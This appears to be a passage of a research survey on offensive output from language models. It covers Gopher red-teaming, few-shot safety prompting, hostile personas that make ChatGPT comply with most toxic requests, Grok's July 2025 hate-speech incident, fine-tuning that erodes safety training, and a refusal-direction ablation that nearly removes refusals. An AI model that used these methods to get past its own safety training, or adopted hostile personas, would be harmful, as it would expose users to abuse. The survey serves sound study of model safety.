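In the prompt's sample conversation, Gopher says that its training taught it to have no opinions on political, social or religious issues. In several of the flagged replies, Gopher mentioned this rule or its creators' wishes and then broke the rule. Characters who announce a rule before breaking it are common in human writing, so a rule in the prompt may make both polite replies and replies like these more likely.

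Other failures came from the training text, where one joke about dyslexic people appears 546 times. Gopher repeated it when asked about laughter or its recent achievements. Perez and colleagues suggest removing such passages before training future models.

Some of the flagged replies would not offend most readers. The classifier flagged 46% of the replies that mentioned invisibility, often because Gopher had chosen it as a superpower so that it could spy on people. One of the replies it rated most likely to be offensive described killing Hitler when he was a baby. The 3.7% therefore includes undesirable replies other than insults and slurs.

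### After the first offensive reply

Perez and colleagues also generated whole conversations, with one copy of the base model playing the user and Dialogue-Prompted Gopher replying. They produced 4,000 conversations for each of several kinds of simulated user, and Gopher replied up to eight times per conversation. When the simulated user was hostile, Gopher's rate of offensive replies tended to rise during the conversation. With every kind of user, including a friendly one, the next reply was more likely to be offensive if the earlier ones had been. The team plotted these results as curves and did not state the exact rates.

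This pattern could arise from feedback, as with errors in long texts, or because some conversations were riskier from the start. Feedback is the more obvious explanation, since a conversation that already contains an insult looks like the kind in which people insult each other.

Suppose that 90% of conversations carry a 2% risk of an offensive reply at every turn, and the other 10% carry a 40% risk. The risk never changes within a conversation, so an insult has no effect on later replies. The chance of an offensive first reply is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 5.8%. If the first reply was offensive, the conversation is probably one of the risky ones, and the chance for the second is

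(0.9 × 0.02^2 + 0.1 × 0.4^2) / 0.058 ≈ 28%

| Earlier replies | Chance that the next one is offensive |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| One, offensive | 28% |
| Two, both offensive | 39% |

The rise in this invented example comes entirely from learning which kind of conversation it is. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could replace an offensive reply with a harmless one, leave the rest of the conversation unchanged, and compare what Gopher writes next in each version. Perez and colleagues did not run this test, but Sinha and colleagues did something similar for arithmetic by putting artificial errors into a model's earlier answers.

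A model's offensive replies probably still make its later replies somewhat more likely to be offensive. *GLaM* showed that a base model's continuations become more toxic as the prompt does, and the prompt includes the model's earlier replies. One of Perez and colleagues' sample conversations also suggests that users don't provoke every offensive reply. The classifier found nothing offensive in the user's messages, which were about studying for a test, but Gopher called the user dumb in its first reply and stayed insulting for most of the conversation.

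The classifier may exaggerate the effect because it also reads the earlier conversation. In its training data, people and the chatbot took turns, with people going first, and people's messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the chatbot's. The classifier learned to use this pattern, and flagged far too many of the test questions until the team put "Hello" before them to shift their position. It could also have learned that a reply in an offensive conversation is probably offensive, and so flagged mild replies that came after an insult.

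Perez and colleagues recommend stopping offensive conversations as early as possible. This is sensible under either explanation, because one offensive reply predicts more, whether it causes them or is only a sign of a risky conversation.

### Why the three rates differ

| | Few-Shot Bot | GPT-3 | Dialogue-Prompted Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One friendly example dialogue | A line introducing a Reddit thread | A description of a polite assistant and 13 sample exchanges |
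| Inputs | Four sets, from pleasant to provocative | Reddit threads, many chosen for hostility | Mostly ordinary questions |
| Judge | Two automatic detectors | Five crowd workers | One classifier |
| Threshold | A flag from either detector | Two votes of five | Estimated probability of 0.5 |
| Sampling | Greedy selection | Top-p of 0.9 | Top-p of 0.8 |
| Offensive replies | 6.1% to 23.3% | 19% | 3.7% |

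The inputs probably explain most of the spread. With the same model, prompts and detectors, Few-Shot Bot's rate was almost four times as high for adversarial inputs as for safe ones. Gopher's rate was about eight times as high for offensive questions as for inoffensive ones. If half of Gopher's questions had been offensive, its overall rate would have been about

0.5 × 3.2% + 0.5 × 26% ≈ 15%

which is not far below GPT-3's 19%. The calculation is rough, because an offensive question to a chatbot is not the same as an offensive comment in a Reddit thread. But it shows that the gap between 3.7% and 19% could arise even if the two chatbots behaved almost identically.

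The choice of judge can also change a rate considerably. Baheti and colleagues later ran GPT-3 on 500 other threads that ended in an offensive comment and used a classifier instead of crowd workers to judge the replies. It flagged 41% as offensive. At that rate, the 1,000 threads in the main study selected for an offensive last comment would alone have produced 410 offensive replies, more than the 389 that the workers found in all 2,000 threads. Either the classifier flagged more replies than people would have, or the 500 threads were more hostile.

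The choice of threshold has a similar effect, but the three thresholds are not on the same scale. Two votes out of five means that some readers objected, whereas a probability of 0.5 is a program's estimate for a single yes-or-no label. Raising either threshold would lower the rate, by an amount that depends on how many replies are borderline.

The effect of the prompt is the hardest to estimate. Under the Bayesian account of prompts, an introduction to a Reddit thread should make GPT-3 write like a Reddit user, including the insults, while Gopher's prompt should favour a polite assistant. The results are consistent with this, but no team ran its model on the same inputs with and without its prompt, so the polite wording may have prevented many offensive replies or very few.

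## Changing the prompt to reduce offensive replies: OPT and later models

*Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) gave several models the same provocative messages, preceded by zero to ten example conversations. The chatbot tests of GPT-J, GPT-3 and Gopher lacked this comparison. With the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open base model from Meta, ten well-chosen examples cut the share of unsafe replies from 42% to 22%.

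### Choosing examples for each message

The examples came from ProsocialDialog, a collection of conversations in which one speaker says something offensive or unethical and the other replies constructively. The pool held 42,304 conversations. For each new message, the method has four steps:

1. The software compares the message with the conversations in the pool and picks up to ten.
2. It puts them at the top of the prompt, best match first. Each begins with the line "A conversation between two persons", and labels mark the speakers as Person 1 and Person 2.
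3. It adds the real conversation in the same format, ending with the label of the speaker who is due to reply.
4. The model writes the reply at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.85, and the software cuts it off at the first line break.

The method needs no training, but it puts up to ten offensive remarks into the prompt, because every safe reply comes with the remark it answers. Base models tend to write more toxic text after toxic prompts, so the examples could have made the replies more offensive.

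Meade and colleagues compared three main ways of picking examples. The first picks them at random. The second uses BM25, a standard search formula that ranks conversations higher when they share words with the message, especially rare ones. The third uses a "dense" retriever, a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, so it can match two sexist remarks with no words in common.

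The table shows the share of OPT's replies that three classifiers flagged. The roughly 1,000 test messages came from DiaSafety, a collection of remarks that can provoke unsafe replies from chatbots. The main classifier takes both the message and the reply as input.

| Examples in the prompt | Main classifier | Hugging Face toxicity classifier | ToxiGen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 23.1% | 39.1% |
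| Random | 31.7% | 17.4% | 35.5% |
| Picked by BM25 | 28.8% | 16.4% | 34.8% |
| Picked by the dense retriever | 22.4% | 13.9% | 30.8% |

Random examples achieved roughly half of the total reduction, as measured by all three classifiers. The size of that total is less certain, because the dense retriever's examples removed 47% of the main classifier's flags but only 21% of the ToxiGen classifier's. BM25 did not clearly beat random choice on DiaSafety across model sizes, perhaps because each test message is a single remark with few words to match.

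LLaMA, another base model, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further on ChatGPT's replies, showed similar trends. Examples also reduced OPT's share of flagged replies to ordinary messages about social situations, from 16.8% to 10.1%. Some of those flags are probably false alarms, as with Few-Shot Bot's replies to polite chat.

### Why random examples help and similar ones help more

Under the Bayesian account of prompts, even an unrelated safe example is evidence that Person 2 answers bad remarks calmly. An example in which Person 2 discourages shoplifting therefore makes Person 2 less likely to join in with a sexist joke.

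Several follow-up tests support this explanation. Examples of safe replies to offensive remarks generally improved safety more than ordinary friendly conversations did, so the model picks up more than a civil tone. Few-Shot Bot, whose examples were all friendly chat, might have handled abuse better with an example of someone responding to it.

The team also reduced the pool to ten conversations, few enough for a developer to write by hand, and still found a substantial reduction in toxicity. With ten examples in the prompt, every message then gets the same ten, so retrieval no longer affects which examples are used.

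In another test, the team shuffled the safe replies among the examples, so that a reply often followed a remark it was not written for, and this did no harm. Shuffling all the lines, including the offensive ones, did the most damage. Person 2 could then make the offensive remark, so the examples no longer showed that Person 2 was the civil speaker. The first result resembles Min and colleagues' finding that random labels in the examples do little harm. However, the dense retriever had picked all ten examples for their similarity to the message, so a misplaced reply was probably still about a related subject, which weakens the result.

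Similar examples help more because they supply specific objections as well as a tone. One test message was a question about whether a racial group was genetically inferior. Without examples, OPT generated a "no" followed by a claim to have statistics that supported the idea. With ten similar examples, it generated a reply that it was wrong to think of anyone as inferior. An example of a calm reply about shoplifting would have helped little with that answer.

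The order of the examples made little difference, unlike in GPT-3's labelling of film reviews, presumably because all the examples here point toward the same kind of reply.

### Human ratings of the replies

A chatbot that only apologized would be safe but useless, so the team also asked people to compare replies from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT with and without ten examples from the dense retriever. The model replied to 150 messages from each of two collections, and three people judged each pair of replies.

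| Messages | Quality | Preferred with examples | Preferred without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsocialDialog | Prosocial | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| ProsocialDialog | Engaging | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| ProsocialDialog | Coherent | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| DiaSafety | Prosocial | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| DiaSafety | Engaging | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| DiaSafety | Coherent | 50% | 17% | 33% |

Meade and colleagues describe these figures as majority votes over 150 messages, but they look like shares of the 450 individual ratings. For example, the unrounded 71.11% matches 320 of 450 ratings, but no whole number of messages out of 150 gives that percentage.

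The examples made replies more prosocial and coherent. The team also concludes that the safety gains did not make replies less engaging, but raters found plain OPT more engaging on ProsocialDialog. That result is uncertain too, because the raters barely agreed about engagingness. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.16 for engagingness on those messages, compared with 0.52 for prosociality.

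OPT prompted with examples also beat BlenderBot 3 on all three qualities in both collections. BlenderBot 3 is a chatbot built on the same base model and trained further on conversations.

One clear drawback was that replies became less varied. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a set of replies repeats the same phrases, rose from 5.6 to 12.3 on ProsocialDialog. Random examples raised it to 13.1, so the repetition seems to come from imitating the style of the whole collection. Replies also became more than a third longer.

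### Examples compared with instructions and further training

The team then compared the examples with other ways of making the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT safer. They tried one prompt with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, and another with a social rule of thumb from the best-matching example. Self-Debias uses the model's own probabilities to find words the model associates with toxic text, and makes those words less likely. The team also fine-tuned OPT on safe replies, including those in ProsocialDialog, and on ordinary chat. Director, which also requires training, uses a safety classifier to lower the probability of toxic tokens during generation.

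The first three columns of figures show the share of replies that each detector flagged on DiaSafety. The last column shows the share that a program classified as relevant to the message.

| Method | Main classifier | Perspective | Word list | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% | 88% |
| "Helpful and harmless" instruction | 37.9% | 19.1% | 11.4% | not reported |
| Rule of thumb | 35.7% | 16.5% | 10.1% | not reported |
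| Ten similar examples | 22.4% | 10.7% | 5.8% | 87% |
| Self-Debias | 32.9% | 14.7% | 8.0% | 85% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 25.8% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Director | 20.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 72% |

The written instruction reduced offensive replies less than half as much as random examples did, and about a fifth as much as similar examples, as measured by the main classifier. This is unsurprising for a base model like OPT. The rule of thumb also did worse than random examples, even though the software had picked it to suit the message. A rule, unlike an example conversation, doesn't show the model what a good reply looks like.

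Whether examples reduce offensive replies more than fine-tuning does depends on the detector. The main classifier flagged slightly fewer replies from the model with examples than from the fine-tuned model, but Perspective and the word list flagged about twice as many. Meade and colleagues suggest that Perspective wrongly flags constructive replies because it scores them without the message they answer. A word list has the same weakness. The model with examples may also have produced more replies that were actually rude.

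The trained versions had low rates of offensive replies, but their replies were less relevant. For example, Director responded to a slur about Chinese people by saying only that the opinion was quite wrong. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the replies written with examples won 69% of comparisons with other versions of OPT, excluding ties. Both trained versions won about 42%, almost the same as plain OPT. The team warns against relying on this judge alone.

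### Polite instructions in newer models

A model trained to follow instructions should respond better to a request for politeness. *Whispering Experts* tested this with Falcon-7B-instruct on half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. Polite instructions reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average (about 22%). Combining them with a change inside the network reduced it by a factor of 2.35 (about 57%).

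That change weakens neurons that are more active on toxic sentences than on harmless ones. The team multiplied each such neuron's output by

α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

where AUROC is the chance that the neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random harmless one. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, keeps its full output. One with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect toxicity detector is switched off.

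*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reused ten of the polite instructions on newer models. These were three sizes of Qwen3 and one of SmolLM3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The paper compared the instructions with fine-tuning and with three kinds of activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it generates text. To provoke toxic output, it used the prompts from *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024). These 2,546 messages were filtered from more than a million real conversations with chatbots and include attempts to get around safety training.

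A language model rated the toxicity of each output on a three-point scale, and its rating matched a human's in 172 of 200 cases. By these ratings, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than instructions and fine-tuning did, often by a clear margin. Steering worked less well on the instruction-tuned models than on the base models, but it usually still reduced toxicity at least mildly.

The effect on fluency is harder to judge, because the fluency results come from a different task, in which the models had to write about a given subject, such as carrots. In base models, steering strong enough to work often produced repetitive text, including one output that kept repeating that if you are a carrot, then you are a carrot. Instructions got the models to mention the subject without making the text repetitive. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent under every method, partly because steering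 hardly changed what they wrote.

Instructions to be polite therefore probably reduce fluency only slightly in both kinds of model, but an instruction to discuss carrots only indirectly tests the effect of an instruction to avoid insults. The study also does not establish how much steering reduces fluency when it is used to remove toxicity, the task on which steering did best.

The wording may have made the instructions less effective. Most of them ask the model to complete a text politely, which suits unfinished sentences better than chat messages, and some of the chat messages are written to override safe behaviour. Macocco and colleagues note that more sophisticated prompting methods might work better.

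### Hostile instructions

Hostile instructions can change a model's output more than polite ones. In tests of Falcon-7B-instruct, hostile instructions raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58 on average.

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, found a much larger effect in the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT in March 2023. They used the system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, to make the model speak like a particular person. The model then continued 2,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen evenly from across the toxicity scale. In a second test, they mostly asked it to say something bad about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and kept the highest of up to five toxicity scores for each.

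| Persona | Half-sentences, average score | Requests, average of highest scores | Chance of complying with a toxic request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.09 | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.11 | 0.14 | 38% |
| "A bad person" | 0.42 | 0.62 | 96% |
| "A nasty person" | 0.53 | 0.63 | 92% |

The kind persona did not lower the score on half-sentences. ChatGPT's further training had already made it polite by default, so a kind persona could improve its replies only slightly, while a hostile one could make them much worse. Personas of dictators averaged 0.16 on the half-sentences, far less than "a bad person". Naming a hated figure apparently affected the tone less than asking directly for a bad character.

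Hostile examples should have a similar effect on base models, which already complete toxic half-sentences with more toxic text. The damage from shuffling all the lines in OPT's examples supports this, although that test did not use consistently hostile examples.

### Grok in July 2025

Prompt text also appears to have caused a public failure of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 accidentally restored old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

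xAI says that it ran ablations, tests that remove or change one part at a time, and traced the behaviour to three lines, which Willison (2025) also reprints. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

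Only the first of these lines invites offence. Telling a model to match the tone of a post is harmless in a friendly thread, but in a hostile one it amounts to telling the model to be hostile. xAI reported that the lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to put engaging replies ahead of its core values.

Grok is a chatbot trained to follow instructions, not a few-shot-prompted base model, and xAI blamed instructions rather than worked examples. The case still resembles GPT-3's replies in Reddit threads, because earlier posts set the tone in both. A base model continues that tone by default, whereas Grok seems to have done so because of instructions in its prompt.

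This account comes from xAI, and its statement gives no rates of offensive replies with and without each line. The timing supports the account, since the posts began soon after the update. But xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines that it could delete, and its tests do not explain why the model produced such posts so readily once the instructions changed.

### What a prompt leaves in place

Even with ten similar examples, the main classifier flagged 22.4% of OPT's replies to provocative messages. If a user sent five such messages and each carried that average risk, the chance of at least one flagged reply would be

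1 − (1 − 0.224)^5 ≈ 72%

compared with 94% without examples. The true figures would be lower if a few kinds of message caused most of the failures.

Prompting does not explain all of the 22.4% of replies that were flagged. Director, which had additional training, still had 20.2% of its replies flagged, so some of these messages may be hard for any method to answer inoffensively, and some of the flags may be wrong. But some replies were real insults, such as when a user called OPT a stupid tryhard and the model, with ten similar examples in its prompt, told the user to admit to not being very good at anything.

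Examples and instructions make an offensive reply less likely, but they do not remove what the model learned from its training text, and what the user writes afterwards can weaken their effect. Meade and colleagues tested conversations of at most two exchanges, so it is unclear how well ten polite examples would work against a long run of abuse.

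## Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model

Instruction tuning changes the model itself, so it should reduce offensive output even when nothing in the prompt discourages it. To test this, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, gave the same prompts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models. The tuned version wrote less hateful text in every pair, but further training on harmless data undid most or all of the improvement in three of the four tuned models.

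### Four pairs of models

The test used 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, and another thousand were prompts from the same collection that scored above 0.75 for severe toxicity. The remaining 400 were about race, gender, age and religion, with 100 on each. The models generated up to 50 tokens per prompt at a temperature of 0.

An output counted as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5. The classifier detects only hate speech, so these rates are probably lower than Perspective would give.

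| Model | All prompts, base | All, tuned | Severely toxic, base | Severely toxic, tuned | Random, base | Random, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 14.0% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Llama 2 is a partial exception. Its tuned version had more flagged outputs than its base version on the random prompts (28 against 22) and on the prompts about gender (15 against 7 out of 100). The first difference could easily be chance, but the second is less likely to be.

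For the statistical comparison, the team used the raw scores instead of the share above 0.5. They assumed that each model's scores follow a t-distribution,

y ~ t(ν, μ, σ)

where μ is the centre, σ the spread and ν the weight of the tails, and estimated how far μ differs between the two versions. All four pairs showed a credible difference in favour of the tuned version.

Because a t-distribution has heavy tails, a few extreme scores barely move μ, and here the extreme scores are the hateful outputs. If 95% of a model's scores are near 0 and 5% are near 1, μ will be near 0. The credible differences could therefore come mostly from small changes among harmless outputs. But comparing the shares of hateful outputs directly leads to the same conclusion. The smallest gap, Llama 2's 2.9 percentage points, is nearly four times its standard error of about 0.8.

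### Why tuning lowers the rate

At a temperature of 0, tuning can change the output only by changing which token is the most probable at some step. A common form of preference training rewards the replies people prefer and penalizes the model for moving away from its base version. The ideal result of this training is

P_tuned(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a reply, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tuning thus reweights the base model's replies, and any reply with nonzero probability before tuning still has nonzero probability afterwards.

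Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, an insult and a polite answer, and the insult's reward is lower by 3β. Tuning then divides the odds of the insult by e³, or about 20. The insult's probability would fall from 5% to 0.26% for an ordinary prompt, and from 60% to 6.9% for a hostile one. With greedy selection, the hostile prompt always produces the insult before tuning and never afterwards, but with sampling the tuned model still produces it about once in 14 attempts. Tests at temperature 0, like this one, can therefore make tuning look more complete than it is.

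Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, looked for this change inside Pythia 1B, a small open model. They tuned it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then read out both versions' next-word predictions at each layer, using 426 prompts for which the base version predicted a toxic word. The predictions were nearly the same until the last three layers. At the final layer, the average probability of the toxic words was 0.16 in the base version and 0.13 in the tuned one. DPO seems to have adjusted the output at a late stage and left most of what the model had learned in place. If tuning works similarly in larger models, that would help explain why further training can undo it so easily.

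### Further training on harmless data

Hawkins and colleagues trained the tuned models further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers that contains no intentionally toxic text. They made one pass through the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small number of added parameters. They included two of Microsoft's Phi models, which have no public base versions.

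| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, then trained on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The rise was credible for every model except Llama 2. (The text of the paper gives Llama 2's fall as 0.1 points, while the table implies 0.5, but neither is a credible change.)

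The team suggests that the models may either lose their safety training, which should move them back toward their base rates, or learn a new style from Dolly, which should bring them all to similar rates. The second explanation fits somewhat better. Gemma 2B had the lowest base rate but finished with the highest rate, and the six models finished within 3 points of each other after starting almost 6 points apart. But the evidence is weak, because most of the base rates are in the same range and the team trained each model only once.

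As with Dolly, average toxicity rose when Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on five groups of unrelated tasks. The most toxic version was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

Their main contribution is a way to notice such changes with few prompts. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed. After each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

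S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

where b and b′ are the toxicity scores of the old and new models' replies, φ is a small network trained on the earlier scores to tell the two models apart, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the real change is no larger than ε, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A wealth of 20 is therefore good evidence of a change. If the wealth grows by 1% per prompt, it gets there after ln 20 / ln 1.01 ≈ 301 prompts. In a trial with versions of Llama 3 trained to be unsafe, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered ones.

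Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other developers had tuned further and shared online, and found that the purpose of the tuning did not reliably predict the result. An "uncensored" Llama 2 had a rate of 10.0%, but a Gemma 2 2B altered to stop refusing requests had a rate of only 0.8%, slightly above the original version's 0.6%. A model can apparently lose much of its tendency to refuse without writing more hateful text.

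### Refusing a request and writing an insult

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured refusal and toxicity separately. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, another general set of instructions, after removing questions about safety. Then they gave the models the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal, and used another language model to judge how many requests the models fulfilled.

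Training on either dataset substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests. The exact share varied across the five random seeds used for each training run. The range was widest for Llama, which fulfilled 73% to 82% of requests after four passes through Dolly.

The team also used Perspective to score the toxicity of replies that fulfilled requests for hate speech. Mistral's replies became more toxic on average after training on Dolly, and its worst replies became much more toxic. Llama fulfilled more requests than before, but the average toxicity of its replies changed little.

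A reply's Perspective toxicity score did not always match the judgment of whether it fulfilled the request. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, Mistral wrote a list that scored 0.90. Llama answered the same request with a gloomy remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 and was counted as fulfilling the request, although off-topic would be a better description. When asked to abuse Asian students, Llama refused and called the user xenophobic. That refusal scored 0.55, above the usual threshold for toxicity.

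This experiment may not show a loss of safety training. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the base models, which don't have "Instruct" in their names. If the team trained those, Dolly and Alpaca may simply have taught them to carry out requests, including harmful ones. In a further test, Llama ended up far less harmful when trained on its own answers to the same questions than when trained on the datasets' answers. The team concludes that new content causes the damage, not the mechanics of training. But the result would also fit a base model, because its own answers would teach it little about following instructions.

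### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any instruction tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, an Alignment Forum post, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, using greedy decoding. The prompt labelled the request as the user's and ended with a label for the assistant's reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for their tuned versions. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests.

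A base model can refuse requests without having learned from ChatGPT's text. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the requests, although its training web pages were collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. One suggested explanation for refusals is that models learn how an assistant responds from the many replies by ChatGPT and similar assistants now on the web. This could still apply to the other two models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

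It may still affect how a base model refuses. Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chat model would, while LLaMA 1 was short and blunt. The team also found a difference inside the networks. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gave a "refusal direction" r. They then removed that direction from every activation x:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

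with r scaled to length 1. This almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma but not in LLaMA 1. Tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that Qwen and Gemma already had, and to have changed LLaMA 1 more. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, so its age may not be the reason.

The prompt probably explains part of the 48%, because it labels the next speaker as an assistant, and fictional and real assistants often refuse to do terrible things. A commenter on the post reported that Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older text collection, refused 13% of harmful requests with plain labels. The model refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, although it often did so by claiming not to understand.

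Developers' choices about training data are another possible cause. Other participants pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its training data, and that Qwen 2's developers had added instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. It is unknown whether Qwen 1.5 had similar data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent Llama and Mistral base models may also have trained on other models' output. A researcher could separate these causes by training otherwise identical models on unfiltered web pages from before and after 2022.

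A base model that refuses harmful requests can still write offensive text when the prompt is a half-sentence, which contains no request to refuse. The base version of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of the Gemma model that refused, continued 10.4% of the severely toxic half-sentences with hateful text.

### Filtered and synthetic training text

Microsoft's phi-1.5 is an early example of a base model trained mostly on text that other language models wrote. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023) trained it on about 30 billion tokens, nearly all synthetic textbook-style text, plus some filtered code. It could follow simple instructions without any tuning, which they tentatively attribute to the exercises and answers in the textbooks.

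They also wrote 86 prompts to provoke toxic output and graded the continuations by hand.

| Model | Failed | Did not understand | Failures among prompts it understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 34 | 4 | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54 | 13 | 74% |
| Falcon 7B | 50 | 17 | 72% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. One prompt had an AI that had just become self-aware describe what it would do first. Falcon's continuation was about killing people, as in much science fiction, while phi-1.5 wrote about trying to understand human motives. The synthetic text is a likely reason for the difference, but the three models also differ in size and design, and phi-1.5's developers did the grading.

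Coalson and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training several versions of Pythia 1B from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. The table shows each version's toxicity probability over 25 continuations, as scored by the Detoxify classifier, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Training | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | LAMBADA |
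|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 33.5% | 84.8% | 50.9% |
| Without documents that contain banned words | 26.0% | 63.7% | 49.8% |
| Without toxic documents | 20.1% | 51.3% | 49.1% |
| Unfiltered text, then DPO | 17.4% | 69.2% | 54.4% |
| Penalty on toxic tokens | 2.9% | 10.1% | 46.4% |

DPO did slightly better than filtering when prompts were non-toxic but much worse when they were toxic. The formula for preference training predicts a similar pattern, because tuning reweights the base model's possible replies, and a toxic prompt makes toxic replies more probable in the base model.

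The penalty in the last row is IF-GUIDE, the team's own method. It estimates which training tokens most increase the probability of toxic text, selects up to 2% of all tokens, and trains the model to make those tokens less likely. Detoxify also helped choose the examples that guide the method, so its figures may overstate the improvement. Across all prompts, Detoxify's figure fell from 59.1% to 6.5%, while the figure from another classifier, built to find subtler toxicity, fell only from 56.3% to 23.0%.

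Newer projects combine filtering with synthetic text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered 600 billion tokens, rewrote harmful web pages in a safer form, and added dialogues in which a harmful request is refused. These changes reduced the attack success rate, which measures harmful responses in general rather than toxicity specifically, from 38.8% to 8.4%.

Filtering training data may protect less durably against insults than against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats made models resist later tampering, but that filtering toxic text does not seem to give the same protection. Insults probably require so little specialized knowledge that a model can pick them up again from a prompt or a little further training.

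Removing all toxic text from training data can be counterproductive if developers plan to steer the model afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers mixed text from the forum 4chan into otherwise clean data. More 4chan text made the base model steadily more toxic, but up to a point it made the steered model less toxic. Tests of the networks suggest that the extra examples gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which is easier to suppress.

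### Rates for recent models

Toxicity rates for open base models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Researchers still mostly test older ones. The replication study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* used GPT-2, and *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) used GPT-2, GPT-J and Mistral 7B.

Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, is among the newest models with published rates for both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested both with the prompts from *DecodingTrust*. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested only the instruction-tuned version, using prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

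| Test | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, random prompts | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Hawkins and colleagues, severely toxic prompts | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, non-toxic prompts | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, toxic prompts | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, ToxiGen prompts | not tested | 39.5% |

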